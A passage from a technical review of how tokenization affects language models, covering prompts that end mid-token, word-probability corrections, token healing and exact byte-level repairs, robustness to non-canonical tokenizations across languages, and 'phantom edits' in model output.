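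Lundberg and Ribeiro also found that about 70% of StableLM's 10,000 most common tokens are the beginning of a longer token. This figure overstates the practical risk, because the distortion matters only when the intended continuation would have been part of the same token. Someone who ends a prompt with "the" usually means the whole word, so ruling out "then" and "there" does no harm.

### Where words and tokens disagree

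In English, a writer can mostly avoid the problem by ending the prompt with a complete word and no space after it. The next word, with its leading space, then starts a new token. Prompts that end in punctuation are less safe, as the link example shows.

This advice depends on spaces between words. Chinese and Japanese don't use them, so a token can cross a word boundary. For example, the Qwen3 tokenizer has a single token for 是一个 ("is a"), and a prompt that ends with 是 ("is") stops inside it. German uses spaces but joins words into compounds. "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" (egg) and "gelb" (yellow), but Qwen3's tokenizer splits it into " E", "igel" and "b". In code, tokenizers often merge neighbouring punctuation marks. The string "():" at the end of a Python function header is one token, so a prompt ending in "()" ends partway through it.

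Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 1,000 entries from each of the Chinese and German Wikipedias and marked the word boundaries with existing segmentation programs, including the boundaries inside German compounds. For code, they used 200 snippets in each of six programming languages and counted the end of every punctuation mark as a boundary. The table gives the percentage of boundaries that fall inside a token.

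| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Code (range over six languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 20.0 | 6.5 | 52.5–68.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4 | 4.4 | 50.1–63.6 |
| Hunyuan | 24.9 | 37.2 | 51.3–66.3 |
| Llama 3 | 24.5 | 37.8 | 52.5–68.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9 | 8.1 | 52.5–68.1 |
| Mistral Nemo | 18.1 | 5.5 | 51.0–65.7 |
| Gemma | 14.1 | 3.4 | 16.2–32.8 |

Adding more Chinese tokens to the vocabulary doesn't reliably help or hurt. Hunyuan's vocabulary has 45,131 Chinese tokens and Llama 3's has 4,301, yet their rates for Chinese are almost the same. The rates for German vary much more, and Xu and colleagues don't explain why two tokenizers have rates several times higher than the others.

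These figures are shares of boundaries in finished texts, and people don't stop typing at random boundaries. Someone who ends a Chinese prompt with a full stop may never have the problem. For code, the figures could be too low because they leave out prompts that end in the middle of a name, where programmers often ask for a completion.

### How much accuracy drops

To measure how much ending a prompt mid-token hurts performance, Xu and colleagues needed prompts with only one correct continuation. They asked models to repeat a sentence word for word and supplied the beginning of the repetition. The Chinese prompt, translated, reads "Repeat the following sentence", followed by the sentence, the word "Repeat" and the first part of the sentence again. The sentences came from a translation dataset, and the code came from a set of short programming exercises.

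Each test item had two versions. The word-aligned prompt ended after a complete word or punctuation mark but in the middle of a token. The token-aligned prompt ended just before that token. An answer was correct if it began with the rest of the token or, in the token-aligned version, with the whole token. The token-aligned version should therefore be slightly harder, because the model gets less text and has to produce more.

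The table below shows the results for a selection of the models. The log-probability gap is the average difference in the logarithm of the probability of the correct next token, and the last column converts it into a factor.

| Model and text | Word-aligned accuracy (%) | Token-aligned accuracy (%) | Log-probability gap | Probability lower by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Chinese | 15.36 | 93.92 | −7.49 | 1,800 |
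| Hunyuan-4B, Chinese | 16.36 | 94.00 | −7.04 | 1,100 |
| Qwen3-32B, German | 16.43 | 89.45 | −6.61 | 740 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, German | 27.08 | 88.39 | −4.18 | 65 |
| OLMo2-7B, German | 22.41 | 85.18 | −3.65 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B, code | 5.05 | 88.48 | −7.53 | 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 5.20 | 99.23 | −6.83 | 930 |
| Gemma-3-4B, code | 3.95 | 99.56 | −2.26 | 10 |

The factors assume natural logarithms, the usual convention in machine learning, because Xu and colleagues don't state the base. In different places, they describe the loss as at least two, three, or up to four orders of magnitude. With natural logarithms, the largest average gap is a little over three orders of magnitude and the smallest is one. With base 10, the largest would be more than seven, which fits none of their descriptions.

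Accuracy drops by 61 to 96 percentage points in every case, but the size of the drop doesn't always match the size of the probability gap. On code, Gemma's probability for the correct token fell by only a factor of 10, yet it lost almost all of its accuracy, since a moderate fall in probability is enough to cause an error if another token then becomes more likely.

Some of the wrong answers would do no harm outside this test. After 出现 ("appears"), Qwen3-32B wrote 于 where the sentence had 在, though both can mean "in". Where another sentence had "half of", a model wrote the equivalent of "1/2 of". Errors in code are more serious. Typical ones are leaving out an underscore in "\_\_init\_\_", the name of a standard Python method, or inserting a space after a full stop.

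Xu and colleagues found the same problem in translation and in writing code from a description, so it is not limited to artificial repetition tasks. When prompts ended in the middle of a token instead of at a token boundary, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 50.95% to 15.97% in translation into Chinese and from 71.02% to 5.20% in code. These tasks can have more than one correct continuation, which lowers the scores even for token-aligned prompts.

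The researchers selected only items in which a token crosses the end of the prompt, so the scores are not estimates for Chinese or code prompts in general. Multiplying the share of affected boundaries by the loss at each gives a rough estimate. For Qwen 3 in Chinese, that is 20% of 79 points, or about 16 points for a prompt that stops at a random word boundary. The two figures come from different texts, so the result indicates only the approximate size of the loss.

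In each model family that Xu and colleagues tested, the larger models lost at least as much as the smaller ones. They suggest that larger models fit the tokenizer's output more closely and therefore assign a lower probability to "g" after "process" and "in". That would be consistent with the inference described above, but they didn't test it directly. The result also doesn't mean that larger models are worse at reading oddly split words, because reading such a sequence is a different task from producing one.

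### The end of the continuation

The same distortion occurs when someone uses a model to calculate the probability of a continuation that ends in the middle of a token. In the Llama example, " processin" came out far less likely than " processing" after "natural language", even though every text that continues with " processing" also continues with " processin". The figure for " processin" leaves out all the texts in which the longer token " processing" covers those letters.

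Leading spaces cause a related error in the probabilities of whole words. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, use the sentences "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into " mat" and "ron". Researchers usually calculate the probability of a word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

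P(matron) = P(" mat") × P("ron" after " mat").

The second factor can't exceed 1, so "matron" can never get a higher probability than "mat", even though a person is far more likely to be a matron. The probability of "mat" covers every word that starts with that token, because the space that would show that the word has ended belongs to the next word.

As a result, the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than 1. Oh and Schuler prove this with an extreme case. If " mat" were certain to come next and "ron" were certain to follow it, both "mat" and "matron" would have a probability of 1, for a total of 2.

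Their correction moves the space from the start of each word to the end. For "mat" it is

P(mat␣) = P(␣mat) × P(space after "mat") / P(space before "mat").

Suppose, with invented numbers, that " mat" has a probability of 0.01 and is followed by "ron" 90% of the time and by a space the other 10%. Suppose also that a space always comes before "mat" and after "matron". The usual method gives 0.01 for "mat" and 0.009 for "matron". The correction lowers "mat" to 0.001 and leaves "matron" at 0.009, so "matron" is now correctly ranked as more likely. Pimentel and Meister (2024) independently found the same correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*.

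This matters to psycholinguists, who use a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, to predict how long people take to read it. Oh and Schuler applied the correction to garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation that a later word rules out. In one such sentence, GPT-2 models gave a high probability to a comma after "room", which the sentence lacked. The usual method adds the surprisal from the missing comma to the next word, "turned", because that word's token includes the space before it. Correcting this lowered the predicted slowdown on the two words after "turned". GPT-2 models already underestimated how much such sentences slow people down, so the correction widened the gap between the predicted and human slowdowns.

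The effect on ordinary reading is less clear. Oh and Schuler found that corrected probabilities from the Pythia models predicted reading times less well than uncorrected ones in two collections of English data. Pimentel and Meister found small improvements on the same collections. Oh and Schuler suspect the results differ because the two teams used different statistical models. The correction changes the word probabilities researchers calculate but not the text a model generates.

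### Completion and chat

The partial token problem mainly affects software that has a model continue a text directly, most clearly code editors. *Character Prefix Conditioning* (Jackson, 2025), a post by the makers of the code editor Cursor, describes wrong completions whenever the user's typing position is not at a token boundary. Hayase and colleagues say the problem also affects software that forces a model's output into a prescribed format. They add that tokenizers with multi-word tokens would cause it even in English prompts that end in a complete word.

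A missing line break can also cause this problem. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a tokenizer with tokens that combine punctuation and line breaks, so a multi-line prompt without a final line break may end inside such a token. According to the report, prompts that contain a few worked examples, a common format in model evaluations, are especially exposed. DeepSeek randomly split some of these tokens during training to reduce the resulting bias, but Xu and colleagues note that the company published no comparison showing how well this works.

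Chat systems mostly avoid the problem. They place special tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, and the tokenizer never merges these with ordinary text. The reply therefore starts at a token boundary that also occurred in training, even if the message ends in a stray space or half a word. But if a developer writes the first words of the reply and has the model continue from them, the prompt again ends in ordinary text and can stop in the middle of a token.

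## Repairing the prompt boundary: token healing and exact methods

The end of a prompt forces a token boundary that might not otherwise be there, and software can undo this while the model runs, without retraining it. The simplest repair is token healing, which Lundberg and Ribeiro presented in the article that showed the broken web links. It has four steps:

1. Encode the prompt.
2. Remove the last token, but keep a record of its text.
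3. Have the model choose the next token, allowing only tokens whose text begins with the removed text.
4. Continue as usual.

Vieira and colleagues apply these steps to the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the ", which ends in a stray space. The last token is that space alone, so the software removes it and requires the next token to begin with a space. The most likely such token is " one", and GPT-2 then completes the proverb.

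Their second example is "Hello, worl", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Without a repair, the model's most likely continuation produces "worlwide". Token healing removes the "l" and allows only tokens that begin with "l" after " wor". One of these is "ld", but " wor" followed by "ld" never appeared in GPT-2's tokenized training data, because " world" is a single token. The most likely allowed token is "l", which restores the original split.

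The boundary after " wor" is just as artificial as the one after "l", so the software would have to remove both tokens. Athiwaratkun and colleagues' token alignment can go back several tokens, but there is no way to tell from the prompt how many to remove.

### The exact calculation

The correct distribution of continuations doesn't depend on where the prompt's tokens end. It is the distribution we would see if the model wrote a huge number of complete texts from scratch, and we kept only those that begin with the prompt and looked at how they continue. Unless the prompt is very short, this would discard almost every text, but Vieira and colleagues show how to calculate the same distribution directly.

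The calculation uses the token sequences that cover the prompt. A sequence covers a prompt if its text begins with the whole prompt and its last token is needed to reach the prompt's end. The last token may extend past the end, as " world" does for "Hello, worl". The set of all such sequences is the prompt's covering. For a non-empty string σ and the decoding function κ, it is

C(σ) = { δ₁…δₘ : κ(δ₁…δₘ₋₁) ≺ σ ⪯ κ(δ₁…δₘ) },

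where x ⪯ y means that y begins with x, and x ≺ y means that y begins with x and is longer. Every text that begins with the prompt starts with exactly one sequence from the covering, so the probabilities of these sequences add up to the probability of the prompt:

P(σ) = Σ P(δ), summed over all δ in C(σ).

Here P(δ) is the probability that the model's output starts with the tokens δ. The probability that the next character is c then follows from the definition of conditional probability:

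P(c | σ) = P(σc) / P(σ).

The toy vocabulary from the first section is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose that a model has learned it perfectly and that, at some point in a text, the next word is ␣low with probability 0.45 and ␣lone with probability 0.05. (The numbers are invented, and no other likely word begins with ␣lo.) The prompt stops at ␣lo, which five sequences cover:

| Sequence | Tokens | Canonical? | Probability |
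|---|---|---|---|
| [10] | ␣low | yes | 0.45 |
| [8, 6] | ␣l, o | yes | 0.05 |
| [8, 9] | ␣l, ow | no | 0 |
| [0, 4, 6] | ␣, l, o | no | 0 |
| [0, 4, 9] | ␣, l, ow | no | 0 |

The prompt therefore has a probability of 0.50. If the next letter is w, the string becomes ␣low, and the only sequence covering it with nonzero probability is [10], at 0.45. The probability of w is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is the probability of n, as in ␣lone.

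The ordinary procedure conditions only on [8, 6]. In the training text, this sequence occurs only in ␣lone, so the model gives w a probability of zero. Token healing doesn't help. It removes the o and allows o or ow after ␣l, but ow never follows ␣l, so the model generates o again.

For the prompt "Hello, worl", the sequence "Hello", ",", " world" accounts for 98.2% of the covering's probability in GPT-2, and the version ending in " worldwide" accounts for 0.7%. The ordinary procedure considers only sequences with a token boundary exactly where the prompt ends, and the most likely of these accounts for 0.002%.

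Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024) checked this kind of calculation against a known answer in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*. They generated strings of the letters A and B by a random process in which the last three letters determined the odds of the next, then trained a small model on a tokenized version of the strings. The model's direct predictions of the next letter were badly distorted, but the exact calculation accurately recovered the original odds from the same model.

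### Making the calculation affordable

The covering grows very quickly with the length of the prompt. "Hello, worl" has only 11 characters, but 36,608 sequences cover it. Researchers have found three main ways to reduce the work.

Vieira and colleagues' program reads the prompt one character at a time. At each step it groups the candidate token sequences that differ only in an unfinished last token and keeps only the K most probable groups, so the computation grows in proportion to the prompt's length. The result is approximate, but a small K is enough for ordinary models because nearly all the probability falls on a few sequences. With Llama 3.2 1B, raising K from 2 to 64 slowed the program from 115 bytes per second to 10 and hardly changed how well it predicted the text.

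Phan and colleagues discard the non-canonical sequences, which leaves far fewer to consider, and search from the end of the prompt. For each place where the last token could start, their program finds every vocabulary entry that begins with the rest of the prompt. It then encodes the text before that place as usual and checks whether the combination is canonical. Generating further text one byte at a time takes one run of the model per byte, whereas ordinary generation takes one run per token, which usually contains several bytes.

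Hayase and colleagues also count only canonical sequences, but their system, ByteSampler, arranges them in a tree. In BPE, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical, so ByteSampler can check pairs instead of re-encoding whole strings. Text far enough ahead also cannot affect how BPE splits the current word, so the sequences differ only near the end of the prompt, and the tree is one long path with a few short branches at the end.

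To repair a prompt, ByteSampler picks one branch at random, in proportion to its probability, and the model continues from there. The repair happens only once, so generating the rest of the text takes no extra computation. ByteSampler also has to handle pretokenization rules that depend on the next character. If a prompt ends in a space, for example, whether that space belongs to a following word depends on what comes next, so the tree includes both possibilities.

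Hayase and colleagues compared how much computation each method needs by counting the tokens the model had to process. They used 10,000 random passages of 100 characters, most of which ended in the middle of a word. They tested the beam search separately, so it has no figure in the last column.

| Method | Sequences counted | Result | Average tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | one | distorted | 23.51 |
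| Vieira and colleagues, full covering | all | exact | 2.12 × 10³⁰ |
| Vieira and colleagues, beam search | the most probable groups | approximate | – |
| Phan and colleagues | canonical only | exact, with a reservation | 72.99, or 25.61 with caching |
| ByteSampler | canonical only | exact, with a reservation | 24.24 |

The last two methods ignore the small probability that real models assign to non-canonical sequences. Phan and colleagues argue that this is harmless. They prove that setting these probabilities to zero and scaling up the others never worsens a model's fit to tokenized text, because such text contains no non-canonical sequences.

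Vieira and colleagues prefer to count noncanonical token sequences as well. On the first 4,000 bytes of a Wikipedia test set, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.64 bits per byte with their method and 0.76 with the canonical sequence alone (lower is better). They attribute the gap partly to the probability that the model places on other splits. But the baseline did not scale up the canonical probabilities as Phan and colleagues propose, so the result doesn't show that dropping the other sequences is a mistake. With OLMo 2 1B, ByteSampler scored 0.87 bits per character, compared with 0.85 for the model's ordinary token predictions, so ByteSampler seems to lose little in that case.

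### How well the repairs work

Hayase and colleagues also cut documents off at random characters and measured how often each method correctly predicted the next character. They used 100,000 documents in each language, with OLMo 2 1B for English and Qwen3 1.7B for Chinese. The table shows the average number of extra tokens compared with no repair.

| Method | English accuracy (%) | Extra tokens | Chinese accuracy (%) | Extra tokens |
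|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 29.5 | 0 | 32.8 | 0 |
| Go back 1 token (token healing) | 71.6 | 0.43 | 49.2 | 1.82 |
| Go back 2 tokens | 76.3 | 0.53 | 49.6 | 2.98 |
| Go back 4 tokens | 75.4 | 1.08 | 49.0 | 5.30 |
| ByteSampler | 81.6 | 1.72 | 52.7 | 1.60 |

Token healing alone achieves about four fifths of the possible improvement in both languages. Going back two tokens helps a little more, but going back four is worse than going back two. Hayase and colleagues think this is because the model often rebuilds the removed text from unusual pieces, which disturb its later predictions. Chinese scores are lower than English ones with every repair, because the next character is harder to predict in Chinese.

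The difference between token healing and exact methods is smaller in code completion. Phan and colleagues had CodeLlama 7B fill gaps in Python programs. The prompt gave the code after the gap first, then the code before it, which the model continued. The gap could start anywhere, including inside a token. Without a repair, 45.0% of the completed programs passed their tests. Two methods that go back over earlier tokens, one of them token healing, raised this to 62.7% and 63.0%, and the exact method reached 63.9%.

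An example of the remaining errors comes from a benchmark program that misspells a variable name as "delimeter". The prompt stops after "delim". Without a repair, the model added "ter", because the tokenizer splits "delimter" right after "delim". Token healing produced "delimiter", which is the correct English spelling but the wrong variable name. The exact method added "eter", which matches the rest of the program.

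Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of repair on the repetition task from the previous section. The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy in percent, with its accuracy on token-aligned prompts for comparison.

| Prompt and method | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-aligned, no repair | 15.36 | 16.43 | 5.05 |
| Token-aligned, no repair | 93.92 | 89.45 | 88.48 |
| Word-aligned, token healing | 99.08 | 83.16 | 94.09 |
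| Word-aligned, ByteSampler | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

ByteSampler needed an average of 0.65 extra runs of the model per prompt in Chinese, 1.17 in German and 1.12 in code. It outperformed even the token-aligned prompts, which give the model slightly less text.

Token healing also did worse in German than in the other domains with the other models Xu and colleagues tested. They don't explain this in detail, but one of their example sentences suggests a reason. It contains the compound "Steinstufen" (stone steps), and the prompt ends after "Stein". In the full word, Qwen3's tokenizer puts a boundary after "Ste". If it encodes " Stein" on its own as a single token, token healing will remove that token and then allow only tokens that begin with " Stein". This rules out " Ste", the token that the full word starts with. ByteSampler considers both " Stein" and " Ste".

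The perfect scores are partly due to how easy it is to copy a sentence, but the improvement from 15% to 100% in Chinese is strong evidence that the forced token boundary caused the failures. ByteSampler doesn't change the model's weights or add text to the prompt. It uses probabilities that the model already assigns to token sequences consistent with the prompt, so the model could already predict the correct continuation when the boundary wasn't forced.

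Phan and colleagues' results on standard benchmarks suggest that working with bytes doesn't improve a model in general. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, Mistral 7B scored 62.1% with either tokens or bytes, and Llama 2 7B scored 45.4% with tokens and 45.7% with bytes. When models had to write whole programs from a description, bytes were sometimes slightly worse. The large gains appear when prompts end inside a token, as expected if the boundary causes the errors. Phan and colleagues add that their method can't explain or fix other weaknesses often blamed on tokenization, such as poor arithmetic.

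### What software does by default

Although these repairs take little computation, users can't assume that their software applies any of them. Guidance, an open-source library for controlling a model's output, implements token healing, but Hayase and colleagues show the problem in output from generate(), the standard text-generation function in Hugging Face's widely used library. It is unclear which commercial services repair prompts before passing them to a model. Xu and colleagues advise the companies that run such services to keep the usual deterministic tokenization in training and add a repair when the model is used. A developer who can't control the software can often avoid the problem by ending the prompt a little earlier, at a point where a new token would start anyway.

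## Different tokenizations of the same string

An exact repair of a prompt has to consider several token sequences for the same text, most of them non-canonical, meaning that the tokenizer would not normally produce them. Researchers can also give a model a non-canonical sequence instead of the usual one. This is the cleanest test of whether a model has learned which token sequences are equivalent, because the only change to the text is how it is split into tokens.

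### Counting the splits

In the notation of the first section, where κ is the decoding function, the set of all tokenizations of a string x is

T(x) = { t : κ(t) = x }.

The string " cat" has four characters, counting the space, and three gaps between them. A split either cuts at a gap or doesn't, which gives at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tokenizations:

- one piece: " cat"
- two pieces: " " + "cat", " c" + "at", " ca" + "t"
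- three pieces: " " + "c" + "at", " " + "ca" + "t", " c" + "a" + "t"
- four pieces: " " + "c" + "a" + "t"

By the same reasoning, a string of n characters has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits. The actual number is usually lower because every piece must be in the vocabulary. The toy vocabulary from the first section allows only five splits of ␣low, since it has no entries for lo, ␣lo or low.

A program can count the splits without listing them by working backwards from the end of the string. There is one way to split w, and there are two ways to split ow. There are also two ways to split low, because low has to start with the token l. The whole string can start with ␣ (leaving low, two ways), with ␣l (leaving ow, two ways) or with ␣low (leaving nothing, one way), for a total of five. Zheng and colleagues use such counts to draw splits at random. If the program picks ␣, ␣l or ␣low as the first token with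 probabilities 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 and continues in the same way, all five splits are equally likely.

In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi estimate that a Bengali sentence has around 10⁶⁴ possible tokenizations with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer. It has only a few thousand with Qwen3's tokenizer, because that tokenizer already cuts Bengali into pieces close to single characters.

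A model assigns some probability to every possible tokenization of a string, because the function that produces its predictions never outputs exactly zero. But *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) finds that the canonical tokenization is in practice the most likely one, and that its probability is very close to the total for all the string's tokenizations. The others are therefore rare as output, though this doesn't show how a model responds to them as input.

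### Accuracy on English benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues tested this on three instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to answer requests. They used 20 benchmarks, eleven with multiple-choice questions and nine with short answers. The table shows the share of its canonical score that each model kept with each of the two kinds of non-canonical split, averaged over the benchmarks.

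| Model | Random finer split (%) | One token per character (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 |

These figures are high for input unlike anything in the training data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen solved 87.3% with canonical tokens and 78.8% when every character was its own token. Its scores on two Chinese benchmarks fell by only two to four points. In general, the models did worse when the text was split into more tokens.

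The averages make the weaker models look better than they are because a model can get multiple-choice questions right by guessing. On COPA, a test with two options per question, OLMo's score fell from 93.8% to 60.2% with one token per character. By Zheng and colleagues' measure, it kept 64% of its performance. But guessing alone would score about 50%, so OLMo kept less than a quarter of its lead over guessing. On the harder half of ARC, a collection of science exam questions with four options, OLMo's score fell from 77.0% to 32.4%. Qwen's fell only from 86.4% to 83.8%, so guessing doesn't explain its robustness.

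Zheng and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to be more robust. Three models are a small sample for establishing a trend, but they rank in the same order on both measures.

### When separate letters help

A canonical token hides its letters, so a finer split could be an advantage in tasks about spelling. Zheng and colleagues built several tasks to test this with Llama 3.1 8B. In one of them, the model had to count a letter in a word that its tokenizer stores as a single token. Splitting the text into characters raised accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. Accuracy at finding words whose first letters form a given acronym rose from 49.7% to 57.4%. The largest gain from separate characters was in choosing the right description for a piece of code, where accuracy rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. (Regrouping the digits of long numbers helped arithmetic even more.)

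The gains in counting and acronyms fit the finding that embeddings record spelling incompletely. The gain in describing what code does is harder to explain, since that isn't a spelling task. Zheng and colleagues suggest only that the model may benefit from more direct access to the characters.

The gain does not extend to every task that involves letters. One of the 20 benchmarks, CUTE, tests whether models can manipulate the letters, words and sentences in a text. On CUTE, separate characters lowered Llama's score from 68.0% to 52.7%. Because CUTE doesn't only test letters, the damage to ordinary reading may outweigh any help with spelling.

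### Evidence of reassembly inside the model

A model could only score this well on split text if it recovered the words in some way. Busigin and Pinter, whose work is described earlier, traced the early steps of this process. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) measured how often it succeeds. They took words that Llama 2 7B stores as single tokens, cut each into two to five random pieces, and fed the pieces to the model after 100 tokens of the original text. At each layer, they compared the model's internal vector at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. They counted a word as recovered if the closest embedding was that of the intact word.

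In the best layer, about halfway through the network, the model recovered more than 80% of the words. Across all layers, it recovered 93.2% of them at least once.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested words that the tokenizer always splits. These words have no embedding, so the researchers inserted the model's internal vector for each word into a new prompt that told the model to repeat the word. The model wrote out the full word from that single vector in up to 64% of cases, depending on the layer the vector came from. For 22.6% of the words, no layer worked. The model may never have learned those words as units, although failing to repeat a word doesn't prove that the model can't use it.

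The recovered word matters for what the model does next. The model named a country's capital correctly 95% of the time when the country's name was unsplit and 88% of the time when it was cut in two. When the researchers deleted the internal updates that carried the country's name, which occurred in about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen updates lowered it only to 74%.

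Kaplan and colleagues also tested typing errors by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter in single-token words, which usually breaks the word into several tokens. In the best layer, the model recovered about 40% of these words, half the rate for correctly spelled words that were split in unusual ways. If the extra tokens were the only problem, the two rates should be similar. The wrong letters therefore seem to do considerable harm themselves, though the two kinds of change may also produce tokens that differ in difficulty.

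### Why base models write nonsense

Llama 2 7B, which Kaplan and colleagues tested, is a base model, meaning it was trained only to continue text. Base models can evidently read split words. But when Zheng and colleagues gave base models questions with one token per character, the models wrote mostly gibberish. One answer to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear tio hear". At best, 32% of the words the base models wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words.

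The researchers compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a base model on example instructions and good responses. To find out which part of this stage mattered, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.2 1B several times, changing one thing each time, and tested each version, again on text split into characters. The spelling score below is the share of output words that are common English words.

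| Change to the fine-tuning | Result |
|---|---|
| None | fluent, spelling score 0.79 |
| The model also learns to predict the instructions | still fluent |
| Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replace the chat format | still fluent |
| No labels between instruction and response | gibberish, spelling score 0.07 |
| Chat format kept, but with the start of a response in place of the instruction | gibberish, spelling score 0.18 |

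The model became robust only when its training examples contained both a real instruction and a marked boundary before the response. Such examples can teach it that the response need not resemble the text before the boundary. A base model, by contrast, has learned that text usually continues in the same style.

Zheng and colleagues propose that base and instruction-tuned models both understand words split in unusual ways, but treat them as misspelled. The base model continues with more misspellings, while the instruction-tuned model answers in normal English, as it would if a user had made typos.

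They tested the two halves of this explanation separately with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When prompted to repeat a split word and correct any typing errors, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. The models then had to pick out the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split into one token per character. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

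The result for repetition is convincing and agrees with Kaplan and colleagues. The result for misspellings is weaker evidence, since a model would also score about 50% if it noticed no error in either word. The base models' misspelled output makes Zheng and colleagues' reading the more likely one. If they are right, an instruction-tuned model can answer a question correctly while still processing every word internally as a misspelling.

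### Other languages

English is a favourable case because it makes up a large share of most vocabularies and most training data. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test in 27 languages, with six benchmarks and three instruction-tuned models. They drew their random splits from all possible tokenizations, a few of which are shorter than the canonical one. The table gives the average loss as a percentage of the canonical score.

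| Model | Random split (%) | One token per character (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. In Zheng and colleagues' English tests, it lost 12.3% with random splits and 20.6% with separate characters. Its losses across languages are about twice as large, though the comparison is loose because the benchmarks differ. Larger models seem to be slightly less affected. With random splits, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost 21.1% in maths and 14.6% in reading comprehension, while the 14-billion-parameter version lost 16.2% and 10.8%.

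Ghosh and Jyothi report that random splits do more damage where fragmentation is high, meaning that the tokenizer already uses many tokens per word. Part of their evidence is a statistical model that predicts whether the language model answers a question correctly after a random split. Among questions with the same result under canonical tokens, one more canonical token per word cut the odds of a correct answer to about a third in English. The effect was nearly as strong in Chinese, but in Basque and Italian the odds fell by only about 14%.

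These figures compare questions within one language, so they don't show that accuracy falls more in highly fragmented languages. In some of the most fragmented ones, it falls less. Qwen3's tokenizer breaks Gujarati almost into characters, and a random split lowers the model's accuracy on Gujarati science questions only from 54.3% to 52.6%. Ghosh and Jyothi left Gujarati and several similar languages out of their main results because there is little room to split the text further. Gemma's tokenizer keeps Bengali in larger pieces, and the same kind of split lowers accuracy there from 65.6% to 53.8%. The loss may therefore depend more on how far a split departs from the model's usual tokens than on fragmentation itself.

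Finer splits also make the input longer, which could itself lower accuracy. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi reran the science questions with non-canonical splits of almost the same length as the canonical one. They conclude that the losses largely persist. For splits up to 5% longer, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English. Accuracy rose slightly in French.

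Averaged over the 24 languages with results, the loss is 2.8 points. The canonical scores match those of Qwen3 8B, which lost about 6.5 points on the same benchmark with unrestricted random splits. So less than half of the loss remains when length is held nearly constant. But splits of nearly the same length also leave most words untouched, so the smaller loss doesn't prove that length caused the rest. Still, moving a few token boundaries is enough to lower accuracy in many languages.

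Few users will submit unusual tokenizations of a string, but these can arise when developers prune a model's vocabulary or replace its tokenizer after training. They can also make a model's safety training less effective.

### Do short answers or multiple-choice questions suffer more?

Zheng and colleagues found that all three of their models kept more of their performance on short-answer tasks, while Ghosh and Jyothi found that short-answer tasks suffered more. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits from its own recent output, which is in canonical tokens.

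Guessing accounts for much of the disagreement. Ghosh and Jyothi's multiple-choice questions have four options, so a model that understood nothing would still score about 25%. A short-answer score can fall to almost zero. Dividing the loss by the full score therefore understates the damage to multiple choice. A fairer measure divides it by the model's lead over guessing:

corrected loss = (canonical score − random-split score) / (canonical score − 25).

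Applying this to their published averages for random splits gives the last column.

| Model | Short answer: loss (%) | Multiple choice: loss (%) | Multiple choice: corrected loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 23 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11 | 9 | 14 |

After the correction, Llama and Gemma lose more on multiple choice than on other tasks, and Qwen loses slightly less. The calculation is rough, because a model may fail to name any of the options and so score below 25%. The uncorrected results were also mixed, since Gemma lost more on multiple choice when the input was split into one token per character.

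The choice of tasks matters too. Ghosh and Jyothi used only two short-answer benchmarks, one of which consisted of maths problems. Every model that Zheng and colleagues tested also did worse on maths than its average on short-answer tasks. Llama lost 14% on GSM8K, where models usually write out their working, but less than 1% on DROP, which asks for brief answers about a passage. If a model's own output protected it, one would expect the reverse. Neither study is much evidence that the answer format determines how robust a model is.

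### Phantom edits

Ayoobi and colleagues looked for odd splits in models' output rather than their input. They put brackets around 5% of the content words in news articles and told open models from four families to replace those words and leave everything else unchanged. They sorted the results of more than 11,000 trials into three groups: the model wrote a different word, repeated the word with the same tokens, or repeated it with different tokens. They call the last outcome a phantom edit, because the tokens change but the visible word doesn't.

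One model received "unbelievable" as a single token and returned it as "un", "bel" and "ievable". In another case, "HIV" became "H" and "IV". Ayoobi and colleagues argue that the model in effect mistakes the new tokens for a new word and wrongly treats the task as done. They describe this as a reasoning failure that begins in the tokenizer, and report that larger models don't reliably avoid it.

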